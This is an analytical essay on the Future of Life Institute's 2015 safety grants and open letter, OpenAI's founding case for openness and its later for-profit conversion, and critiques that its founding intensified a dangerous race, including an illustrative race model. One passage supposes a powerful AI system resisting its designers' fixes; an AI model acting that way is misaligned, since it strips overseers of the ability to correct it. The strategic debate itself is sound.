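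The program's biggest weakness, clearer now than it was then, is that few of its projects concerned deep learning, which produced most of the progress in AI over the next decade. Open Philanthropy noticed this gap in 2015 and thought the small budgets might be part of the reason. FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Some applicants also expected the technology to change. One funded project, on how to divide effort between near-term and long-term safety work, was based on the assumption that superintelligent systems would not use "the same architectures we use today". Work on general principles may still apply to deep learning systems, but the program did little to attract the people who were building them.

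### How much difference the money made

The first round of grants was worth about $2.3 million a year if spread over three years, slightly more than GiveWell's estimate of the combined budgets of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes. The grants therefore roughly doubled spending on the subject, counting only those two institutes. Some of the money went to them, but most went to people who had worked for neither.

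It was still a small sum by the standards of AI research. The whole round came to less than a sixth of what Google had paid for Hinton and his two students. Many of the funded projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy said was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Other funding for the field soon far exceeded the program's. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a single $30 million grant, more than four times what all 37 projects had received.

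That later growth makes it harder to know how much credit Musk deserves. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after his gift, and would probably have begun funding safety research within a year or two without him. In that case, Musk's money mainly made the research start sooner. But without FLI's grant competition, which drew nearly 300 applications in under six weeks, a new donor would have had to find researchers one at a time. Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals among the applications than FLI's estimate had implied, but still more than the available money could fund.

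### What the signatures were worth

The open letter may have mattered more than the grants. In it, Hinton, Bengio and the president of the field's main scholarly society said that safety research was worth doing. They were harder to dismiss than Musk, whom researchers could see as a rich man who knew little about AI. A student who wanted to work on safety could now cite these signatories to a supervisor.

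The best evidence that this had practical effects involves the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic research. According to Open Philanthropy, a program director there contacted Russell in 2015 or 2016 partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for wording similar to FLI's call for proposals, and the foundation included some such wording in one of its funding announcements. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the program and a Pentagon research effort on AI systems that can explain themselves, but had no specific evidence for one.

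The signatories, however, had agreed to very little. LeCun signed within weeks of telling Musk over dinner that he was wrong to worry, and nothing suggests that he had changed his mind. He could consistently think that AI systems should do what people want and that talk of human extinction was foolish. Many other machine learning researchers rejected the warnings outright. FLI therefore claimed too much when it presented the letter as a sign that the field had come to share its concerns.

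FLI's supporters can reply that the letter didn't need to change anyone's mind about extinction. A scientist can do useful work on controlling AI systems without believing that they are likely to kill everyone, just as an engineer can work on reactor safety without expecting a meltdown. Dewey drew a similar comparison when he told Vanian that some engineers at a nuclear plant make the reactor more efficient while others make sure it doesn't blow up. On this view, the letter's mild wording helped because it made safety an ordinary research subject that people could take up whatever they thought of Bostrom.

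In January 2017, FLI held a second conference, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on limits to genetic engineering. It then published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants who voted on it. Unlike the 2015 letter, the principles mentioned catastrophic and existential risks by name and called for efforts to reduce them in proportion to their expected impact. One called for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that could improve themselves rapidly. The principles were not binding, but researchers were now willing to publicly endorse the concerns that the letter had left out.

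Another of the principles was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The 2015 letter did not mention competition. After ChatGPT's release, the Argentine newspaper El Cronista noted that FLI's early documents had shown no concern about giant technology companies trying to dominate the field. In The Christian Science Monitor's January 2015 article *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*, Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is to maximise acceleration and steering comes afterwards. That comparison also leaves out the possibility that several crews would race each other and be tempted to spend less time on steering.

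### The people who met there

By the time of Asilomar, OpenAI had joined that race, and some people blamed the earlier conference for it. In a remark collected on the quotation site Quotewise, Yudkowsky recalled a conference, evidently the one in Puerto Rico, on what to do about the risk of AI disaster. "What came out of that conference was OpenAI," he said, and he called it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". In an interview with the podcast Bankless (*Full Transcript*), he also said that his own alarm about AI's direction dated from 2015.

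Musk and Sutskever were both in San Juan. Sutskever also signed the letter, and on 29 June 2015 he spoke at an FLI dinner in San Francisco. A few weeks later he, Musk and Altman dined at the Rosewood. FLI's events put two of OpenAI's founders in the same small group while the plan was taking shape.

But neither Altman nor Brockman appears in FLI's participant list or in the caption of its group photograph. Altman had published his own warnings by early March, and he proposed the laboratory to Musk in May. Musk had already asked LeCun for the names of the best AI researchers, so he hardly needed a conference to meet them. The conference may have made Sutskever easier to recruit, but OpenAI probably did not depend on it.

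The two groups overlapped more afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists both Altman and Amodei at Asilomar. Amodei, who had helped choose which safety projects received Musk's money in 2015, was working at OpenAI by the time of the Asilomar meeting.

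## The founders' case for OpenAI: a counterweight to Google, open to all

Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk on 25 May 2015, while reviewers were still reading the final proposals for Musk's safety grants. He wanted to change who built AI, whereas the grants paid for research that could make it safer regardless of who built it.

The founders never set out their whole case in one place, but their emails, interviews and launch post contain five claims:

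1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing advanced AI.
2. Unless someone else acts, Google will probably build it first.
3. AI is safer in the hands of many people than in the hands of one company or person.
4. A non-profit can put humanity first, because it has no shareholders to enrich.
5. Openness, which means publishing research and code for anyone to use, spreads the benefits of AI and attracts good researchers.

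If all five are true, it makes sense to build an open, non-profit laboratory strong enough to compete with Google.

### A rival to Google

The first two claims come from Altman's first message, in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and expected to recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. Some kind of non-profit would hold the technology for the world, while the researchers would earn "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

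Governments may be able to slow a technology down even if nobody can stop it, and Altman had asked them to do so on his blog that spring. He told Musk that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". But on 24 June he proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, because he thought it would then attract more support. That may have been good tactics, but it put starting the laboratory ahead of pressing for regulation.

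The founders had good reason to think Google was ahead. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since moved to Tesla, told Musk that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading deep learning conference. Berkeley, Stanford and two other top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. It was less clear how close Google was to AGI. In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule is sensible for a company that wants to win, but if every laboratory follows it, they will all hurry more than they need to.

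Musk also objected to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman put the aim more gently in November 2015, writing that he wanted the field to talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

### Many AIs or one

In his email of 24 June, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He proposed a governing board of five people, four of them billionaires: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the board would decide what that meant in unclear cases, which gave five people a great deal of power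 under a plan meant to spread it widely.

When OpenAI launched, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy why he wanted AI to be widely distributed. In the interview excerpt in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, he compared AI to email and phone apps, which give people abilities they would otherwise lack but feel like part of themselves. He wanted AI to extend each person's will in the same way, and not to become "a large central intelligence". Levy asked whether OpenAI would also empower "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, so many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He worried more about a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

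This argument depended on people having similar capabilities. In draft answers for a Wired fact-checker in March 2016, Brockman wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. But publishing code does not make capabilities equal, because people also need computers to run it. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that a laboratory now needed a computer cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. If OpenAI gave everyone the same program, Google could still run a much larger version of it than a university could.

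Giving many people AI also protects against some harms better than others. A million people with good AI systems could probably filter out one person's spam, but they might not be able to stop someone from releasing an engineered virus, which could spread before anyone had made a vaccine. The founders' argument is strongest against the danger of a company or government abusing its power, since other people with comparable AI could resist.

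Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post written six days after the launch, questioned even that case. If a company gained power gradually, the government could regulate it or break it up, as American officials had threatened to do with Microsoft. A company could outrun the government only if its AI improved extremely fast, and then the many equal AIs Altman was counting on would have no time to develop. The founders' argument therefore worked only if AI progressed too fast for governments to handle but slowly enough for many AIs to keep pace with one another. That is possible, since governments often react slowly, but the founders gave no reason to expect it.

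The post's other objection was that talk of who will "use" a superintelligence assumes that somebody can. Altman's answer to Levy covered part of this problem, because other AIs might contain a single system that went wrong. But distributing AI widely does not make any system safe, and the other AIs could contain the faulty one only if they were under control themselves. If everyone ran copies of one published design, the copies might all have the same fault.

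The founders knew that this was a separate problem. They wrote in the launch post that human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI should put increasing effort into safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". But only the safety work addressed this danger, and a laboratory could do that work without giving AI to everyone.

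Distribution was also hard to combine with being first. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to get the best AI results each year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". A laboratory that succeeded would have no equals to keep it in check. Two months later, during talks about a for-profit OpenAI, he and Brockman told Musk that the structure he wanted could let him become a dictator if he chose. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", by DeepMind's Hassabis or anyone else.

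### A laboratory without shareholders

Altman told Levy that OpenAI, unlike Google, would not have to enrich its shareholders. In its launch post, OpenAI said it hoped to become an institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". In June, Altman had suggested applying the same principle to pay by giving researchers shares in Y Combinator, so that their financial gain would not depend on what they built.

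Musk was less committed to making OpenAI a non-profit. On 20 November he suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it, though three weeks later he told Levy that a non-profit would "probably be a good thing to do".

His suggestion was a reply to Altman's plan for a board of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders. Altman also promised that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to that rule. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California, includes the bylaws, and none of their headings mentions the release of technology. The form lists three directors, Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark (also the president), but not Sutskever.

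Under those bylaws, only the directors could elect or remove directors. OpenAI had no shareholders to press for profit, but also no outside members who could vote the board out if it neglected the mission. State attorneys general supervise charities, but the founders' case relied mainly on the directors' good intentions.

### What the founders promised about openness

Musk told Altman on 8 December that "the whole point" of OpenAI's launch post was "to attract top talent". In his draft of the opening, he promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible" so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". An hour later, Altman sent back a shorter version that kept both ideas. Neither draft mentioned that safety might limit what OpenAI shared.

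The published post did mention safety, at least at first. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the launch, quotes the phrase "as is possible safely", which confirms the copy Conn posted. Slate Star Codex quoted the sentence without "safely" on 17 December, so OpenAI may have cut the word within a week.

The founders promised different amounts of openness to different people. The strongest formal statement came in OpenAI's application for tax exemption, which the Associated Press obtained. OpenAI told the tax authority that it would make its research freely available and release software under open source licences, according to the AP's report, *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, carried by ABC News.

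| Date | Audience | What the founders said | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2015 | Musk, privately | They would have "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| 8 December 2015 | State of Delaware | OpenAI would seek to open-source technology "when applicable" | OpenAI |
| 11 December 2015 | The public | OpenAI would strongly encourage researchers to publish, and would share any patents | OpenAI |
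| December 2015 | Levy's readers | "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone" | Slate Star Codex |
| 2 January 2016 | The other founders, privately | It would make sense to be less open as AI came closer | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| 21 March 2016 | Wired, in draft | OpenAI would give away research for now, perhaps not later, but always the benefits | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| September 2016 | US tax authority | Regularly sharing research was "central to the mission" | ABC News |

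Altman's promise to Levy went well beyond what he had told Musk in June. The tax application is harder to excuse, because OpenAI filed it eight months after Sutskever told the other founders that they should eventually share less, and Musk agreed. The application may have accurately described what OpenAI was doing in 2016, but it left out a change its leaders already expected.

OpenAI did disclose the exception on an early page about its mission, where it wrote that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private "when there are safety concerns". It also promised not to keep information private "for private benefit".

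### The $1 billion

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told Brockman to announce $1 billion and added, "This is real." In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was less than a seventh of the announced sum.

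Musk himself gave about $38 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts the figure at $44 million. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Altman had asked him in 2015 for $30 million over five years. So Musk gave more than Altman had asked for, but far less than he had promised, which was to cover whatever others did not provide.

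Other donors fell short, as Musk did. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes of a conversation in November 2017, in which Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and said that people named on the website had not contributed. By then Musk had suspended his quarterly donations. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

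The $1 billion figure made OpenAI look like a match for Google when it was not. Karpathy told Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 were around $250 million, excluding computing, which is well above the total OpenAI's non-profit later reported raising. OpenAI says in its defence that Musk chose the figure, though the other founders published it, and that it had warned at the launch that it would spend little of the money at first.

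### The retreat from openness

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fluent text. It released only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's mission page had allowed for this kind of caution.

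OpenAI kept GPT-3, released in 2020, on its own computers and let outsiders send it requests through an interface called an API. A copy of Wikipedia's article at Akarinohon describes the API as central to OpenAI's first commercial product. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. Withholding these details partly for competitive reasons is hard to reconcile with its promise not to keep information private for private benefit.

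Karpathy made a better argument for secrecy to Musk in January 2018. Google could copy any published advance and run it on a much larger scale, so a poorer laboratory that published everything might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. Sutskever had already reported in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to produce a well-known result, in which simulated bodies learned to run and jump over obstacles. The founders' aim of publishing their research could therefore conflict with their aim of catching up with a richer rival.

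In 2024, OpenAI defended itself by arguing that its mission had never required it to open-source AGI. It said it spreads the benefits through a free version of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. It also cited Digital Green, an organisation that used OpenAI's models to cut the cost of advising farmers in Kenya and India.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI stopped sharing the benefits, but it does not support the argument that many independent AIs would keep one another in check. People who use ChatGPT depend on a system that one company runs and can change or withdraw. OpenAI has released some models for anyone to run, including two language models in August 2025, but not its most capable ones.

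### The for-profit arm

OpenAI had written in its tax application that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", and it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, with a limit on what investors and employees could earn. A year earlier, Altman had considered a cap of 50 times the investment. Under such a cap, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $50 million, and the non-profit would get any remaining profit.

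OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, explains why OpenAI created a for-profit company. The founders had expected to rely on donations, but then found that progress depended on computing power. GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1, released two years earlier. The new company adopted the non-profit's mission and told investors that it came before profit. The non-profit transferred assets to the company in exchange for a stake that an independent valuer had priced.

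Donations in 2018 were disappointing, which supports OpenAI's claim that charity could not pay for this. Musk had also been open to a for-profit company. OpenAI published notes of a September 2017 call in which he talks about moving from a non-profit to something "essentially philanthropic" but with a corporate form. OpenAI says the talks failed because he wanted absolute control.

Brockman's notes from that November are more awkward for OpenAI. He wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a "b-corp" three months later "then it was a lie". By a b-corp he meant a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI replies that he was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms for staying a non-profit, which the founders never accepted. The longer extract supports this reading, but it also shows that Brockman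 understood how much the non-profit form mattered to Musk, the largest donor. Elsewhere in the entry, he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk.

OpenAI's reasoning shows that a charity could not keep up with Google on donations. But OpenAI needed investors only if it had to keep up. Its charter, which the letter quotes, assumes that it did, saying that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge" of AI to influence how AGI affects society. A charity that worked only on safety research would have needed far less money. The nearly $50 million that OpenAI raised in 2018 was more than 20 times what the first round of Musk's safety grants paid out per year.

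### The 2025 conversion

OpenAI announced another restructuring in December 2024 and completed it in October 2025, turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. According to The Next Web, the non-profit kept about 26% and Microsoft held 27%. OpenAI valued the non-profit's stake at about $130 billion in January 2026.

OpenAI argued in its letter to the attorney general that its old structure was driving away investors. Many had declined because they could not buy conventional shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI warned that if it could not compete, AGI would end up with a few companies that had no charitable mission. Altman had made the same argument in May 2015, but OpenAI now used it to justify becoming more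 like the companies it was warning about.

Whether the non-profit gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total, and the company paid out $10 trillion. The non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement, compared with $2.6 trillion from a 26% share alone. If the company paid out only $500 billion, the 26% share would bring in $130 billion, while the old arrangement might have left the non-profit with much less. The caps therefore mattered most if OpenAI built the immensely valuable technology its founders had in mind.

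The non-profit also kept control. OpenAI says the non-profit alone can appoint the company's directors and can remove them at any time. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed on 27 October relies on that control continuing, and California also attached safety conditions. Critics doubted that this control would be enough. The campaign Not For Private Gain argued that, under the plan OpenAI proposed in May 2025, the new company's directors would no longer have to put the charitable mission above everything else. Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects.

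No court has decided whether these changes broke the founders' promises. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after adopting the jury's finding that he had sued too late. OpenAI maintains that it never promised to remain a non-profit. Its certificate of incorporation dedicates its property "irrevocably" to charitable purposes, but does not clearly forbid it from owning part of a business. OpenAI can therefore argue that the charity's property is now its stake in the company, which it still holds for the public.

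The non-profit's board had tried to use its power once, when it removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Almost all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and he returned. The petitioners claimed that the employees wanted to protect their financial stakes, which they had only because of the for-profit arm. In its letter answering the petition, OpenAI called this outrageous and unsupported, and said the non-profit had come out of the crisis stronger, with five new independent directors, a tighter policy on conflicts of interest and a hotline for whistleblowers.

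## The case that founding OpenAI made catastrophe more likely

Critics objected to OpenAI's promise to publish its work and to its giving DeepMind a rival. These objections are independent, because OpenAI would have been a rival even if it had kept its work secret, and publishing could have done harm even if DeepMind hadn't existed, by giving OpenAI's discoveries to people who would use them carelessly.

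### Alexander's argument against publishing

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, opened his December 2015 essay with a parable. In 1920 some wealthy people foresee the atomic bomb and fear that one nation will monopolise it. Their physicists invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T car, and they post the instructions to every household. A small mistake in building the bomb destroys half the world, and within a week both halves have been destroyed.

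The argument concerns two hypothetical researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could kill everyone, and he will test his own for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might get if the best researchers join him. He loses that head start if he publishes as he goes. Even if he decides not to switch on a superintelligence yet, Dr. Amoral can download the design and run it. Publishing therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" decide when it is switched on.

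This argument depends on two premises. The first is that AI abilities will rise suddenly, in what Alexander calls a "hard takeoff". His example is an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. He points out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. He suggests that once researchers understood the basic principles, they might make the remaining progress by simulating more neurons.

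The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks, because people with spears tens of thousands of years ago had brains much like ours. Most of the difference between them and us is accumulated knowledge. Alexander's guess about size has held up better, since OpenAI's language models improved greatly as they got larger, though over years rather than within a month.

The second premise is that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Alexander's example is Google Maps, which after years of corrections still occasionally directed drivers off a cliff. Google can fix the program, but a system of the kind Bostrom described might resist the fix. After a hard takeoff, tests on a version as intelligent as a cow would be little help in predicting how its successor would behave.

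Publishing could end in extinction if both premises are true, but if progress is slow and control is easy, it stops one company from gaining too much power. Alexander did not claim to know which was the case. He thought extinction was so much worse than one company gaining too much power that the founders needed a far stronger argument than they had given.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. He wanted public opinion to turn against big, secret projects. If he was right about computing, most careless people could not run Dr. Good's design. But Dr. Amoral has a supercomputer in Alexander's scenario, and there is no reason to think every company or government that owns one would be careful.

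### Sutskever's reply

FLI put a copy of the Slate Star Codex essay on its website. The unnamed correspondent who warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the risk also sent him a link to the essay and asked for his counter-arguments, in an email dated 2 January 2016 in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accurately restated Alexander's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He did not dispute either premise, but answered that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's explanation that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from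 AI once somebody had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

Sutskever conceded that publishing everything could be dangerous under certain conditions, and he did not call those conditions unlikely. He also wrote that sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", a different reason from the one Altman had given Levy for openness.

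He did not concede that OpenAI was doing harm in 2016, and it probably wasn't, because nothing it could publish then was close to dangerous. His plan is weak because it relies on somebody recognising when AI is getting close, and in a hard takeoff, the case Alexander was worried about, there might be little warning. OpenAI also couldn't take back anything it had already published.

OpenAI did not release this exchange until March 2024, when bloggers such as Willison (2024) began quoting Sutskever's reply. For eight years, people arguing about OpenAI's openness did not know that, three weeks after the launch, its leaders had privately agreed to limit that openness.

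### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom examined what would happen if laboratories became somewhat more open about their code and methods. He believed the paper was the first academic treatment of the question.

He thought the short-term effects were mostly good. Free code spreads useful techniques faster, and some could save many lives by preventing road deaths, which number about 1.2 million a year. He also observed that talented young researchers want to publish to show other employers what they can do, which supports Sutskever's point about recruitment.

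Bostrom saw two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. Openness might ease the political problem by making it less likely that a small group takes everything, which was Musk's argument. But it would make the control problem harder, because laboratories with the same methods differ only in their computers and data, and the leader's advantage shrinks.

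A laboratory with a small lead loses two ways of being careful. One is to pause. Suppose a control method takes six months to design and test, and nobody can start on it until the rest of the AI works. A laboratory that is a year ahead can do this work and still be first, but one that is a month ahead can't. The other is to accept a handicap, such as running a safe system that is a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Bostrom added that having more laboratories near the front makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

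He also argued against the hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. He pointed out that competition among humans did little to protect other hominid species.

Bostrom did not conclude that openness was bad overall, and he thought sharing safety methods seemed good in both the short and the long term. He expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress. He also noted that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published regularly, which limits how much OpenAI could have changed. All three of DeepMind's founders commented on the paper, and they stood to benefit from an argument against close competition. But the academic journal *Global Policy* accepted the paper, and its reasoning does not depend on who benefits.

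In *Clopen AI*, published on FLI's website, Krakovna (2016) wrote that the AI safety community disagreed about openness. She said many people were "justifiably afraid" of letting a few people decide an AGI's values.

The danger Bostrom described comes mainly in the last stages before superintelligence. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, roughly as Sutskever had proposed, so the argument against openness applies much less to the later company than to the laboratory as first announced. The argument against a second laboratory did not weaken in the same way.

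### Two laboratories in a race

An example with invented numbers shows why a rival might matter. Two laboratories are equally advanced, and each chooses how many months to spend on safety before switching on its system. With no safety work, the system has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each month of work lowers this by 5 percentage points until it reaches 10% after six months, and further work doesn't lower it. The first laboratory to finish wins, and if they tie, each has an even chance. Each laboratory gives a score of 100 to winning safely, 60 to a safe win by its rival, and 0 to a catastrophe.

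If both spend six months, each can expect a score of 72, which is a 90% chance of safety multiplied by the average of 100 and 60. But a laboratory that stops after five months is certain to win and can expect 85, even though the chance of catastrophe has risen to 15%. The other laboratory then does better by stopping after four months, and so on.

| Months of safety work by both | Chance of catastrophe | Expected score of each | Expected score of one that cuts another month |
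|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 72 | 85 |
| 4 | 20% | 64 | 75 |
| 2 | 30% | 56 | 65 |
| 0 | 40% | 48 | – |

The two rival laboratories end up doing no safety work, which leaves a 40% chance of catastrophe, although both would have preferred that each spend six months on safety. A laboratory with no rival would spend the full six months, because it would gain nothing by hurrying.

A lead protects against this because a laboratory seven months ahead can do all six months of safety work and still finish first. If publishing its methods cuts the lead to three and a half months, the laboratory can do only three months of that work before a rival that skips safety could overtake it, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 25%. Openness and competition are separate problems, but each can make the other worse.

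The result also depends on how much each laboratory minds losing. If each gave a safe win by the other a score of 90, spending six months each would be worth 85.5, slightly more than the 85 from cutting a month, so neither would cut. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that a DeepMind win would be "really bad news". So the distrust that led the founders to start a second laboratory would also make having two laboratories dangerous.

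Real laboratories are more complicated than this. They don't know exactly how far ahead or behind they are, and some safety work also improves the product, so it delays them little. They could also agree to spend six months each on safety, if each had a way to check on the other. But a false belief about a rival can be enough to make them hurry. The *Book review* reports that, according to Mallaby's history of DeepMind, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced it, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

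*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critique, applied the same reasoning to DeepMind. A credible close competitor would make DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it was by itself. By sharing its results, OpenAI was also helping to create more competitors, which might care less about safety than either lab.

The founders' reasoning also puts no obvious limit on the number of laboratories. If distrust of Google justifies a second, someone who distrusts OpenAI can justify a third. In early 2023 Musk was planning a company to compete with OpenAI, and Zvi begged him not to in *AI 2*, writing that Musk had "once again decided to do the worst possible thing".

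But OpenAI may have joined a race that had already begun. Alexander ended his 2015 essay by saying that people in the field had given him the impression that competition was intensifying. If so, he thought, OpenAI looked like a desperate move by a Dr. Good who needed to take a big risk to get ahead.

### Hassabis's hope for a single team

The race argument depends on there having been a better alternative, which for Hassabis was a single project. Mallaby reports that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre, much as the Manhattan Project had in New Mexico, to work only on safe superintelligence. Altman had used the same comparison in his first email to Musk, but a second, competing project would defeat the purpose of Hassabis's plan.

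Mallaby writes that to people who shared this hope, OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall". Hassabis was also angry for a more personal reason. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who became one of OpenAI's first funders, had heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting of its ethics board at SpaceX, and Hassabis believed they used what they heard to double-cross him. The dates partly support him. Musk did not get the idea for OpenAI at the meeting, because he had agreed to Altman's proposal seven weeks earlier, on 24 June 2015. But he sat on a board meant to oversee DeepMind after agreeing to help start a rival to it.

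It is much less clear that the single project would have happened. People discussed it from time to time, but there is little sign that Facebook, Baidu or the universities would have sent their researchers to a centre led by a Google-owned company. A single project might not have stayed careful either. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. His reviewer is not convinced, and points out that countries more hostile to each other than America and China are today have agreed on limits to nuclear weapons.

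### Yudkowsky's verdict

Yudkowsky went further than the other critics. In a 2021 Twitter thread about the social status of billionaires, he wrote that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that the net impact of the lives of everyone involved was their contribution to that harm, plus "a rounding error". He blamed the launch for destroying a "nascent spirit of cooperation".

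Yudkowsky explained his reasons in the 2023 Bankless interview (*Full Transcript*). He had hoped, when Musk attended the conference on AI risk, that powerful people were finally going to act as if they cared. Instead, he said, they treated the danger as a question of who would get AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build a safe one. He argued that openness would be dangerous even if somebody solved that problem, because he expected any safe and powerful system to depend on deliberate limits to what it could do, and anyone with a copy could remove them.

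Yudkowsky used Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" to argue against openness. If summoning demons is easy and summoning angels is hard, he argued, it makes no sense to put a summoning circle in every household. He also said that Musk chose openness because his friends had called him a Luddite for worrying about AI. Yudkowsky offered no evidence for this, and the founders' emails suggest that they were mainly afraid of Google.

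The size of the charge is hard to reconcile with his other views. TIME (2023) reported that in April 2022 he put humanity's chances of survival at 0%. In the interview he said that it does not matter who builds the first very powerful AI, because everybody dies either way. On that view, DeepMind would probably have killed everyone too, and OpenAI can have destroyed humanity's chances only if cooperation would otherwise have bought enough time to solve the problem. He did say that humanity once had more time and "squandered it", but he did not show that the cooperation of 2015, which was largely one conference, a mild open letter and an ethics board, was likely to have lasted.

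He later gave less weight to the difference between OpenAI and other companies. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him calling OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack". He added that this made no difference, and that the law should shut down all the laboratories alike.

### The replies

Readers of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, discussed his tweet in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One of them turned the charge into three specific harms:

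- OpenAI had spread the belief that researchers ought to share AI with everyone, so whichever laboratory came close to AGI would be under more pressure to publish.
- There were now two leading laboratories, and two are harder to coordinate than one.
- OpenAI had shown publicly that larger language models kept improving, which drew in new competitors and investors.

The same commenter conceded that more laboratories would probably have appeared anyway and that others would eventually have found out about larger models. The commenter added that it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. The remaining objection concerns timing and the number of laboratories, and is much milder than Yudkowsky's. Another reader doubted that there had been much chance of cooperation before OpenAI was founded.

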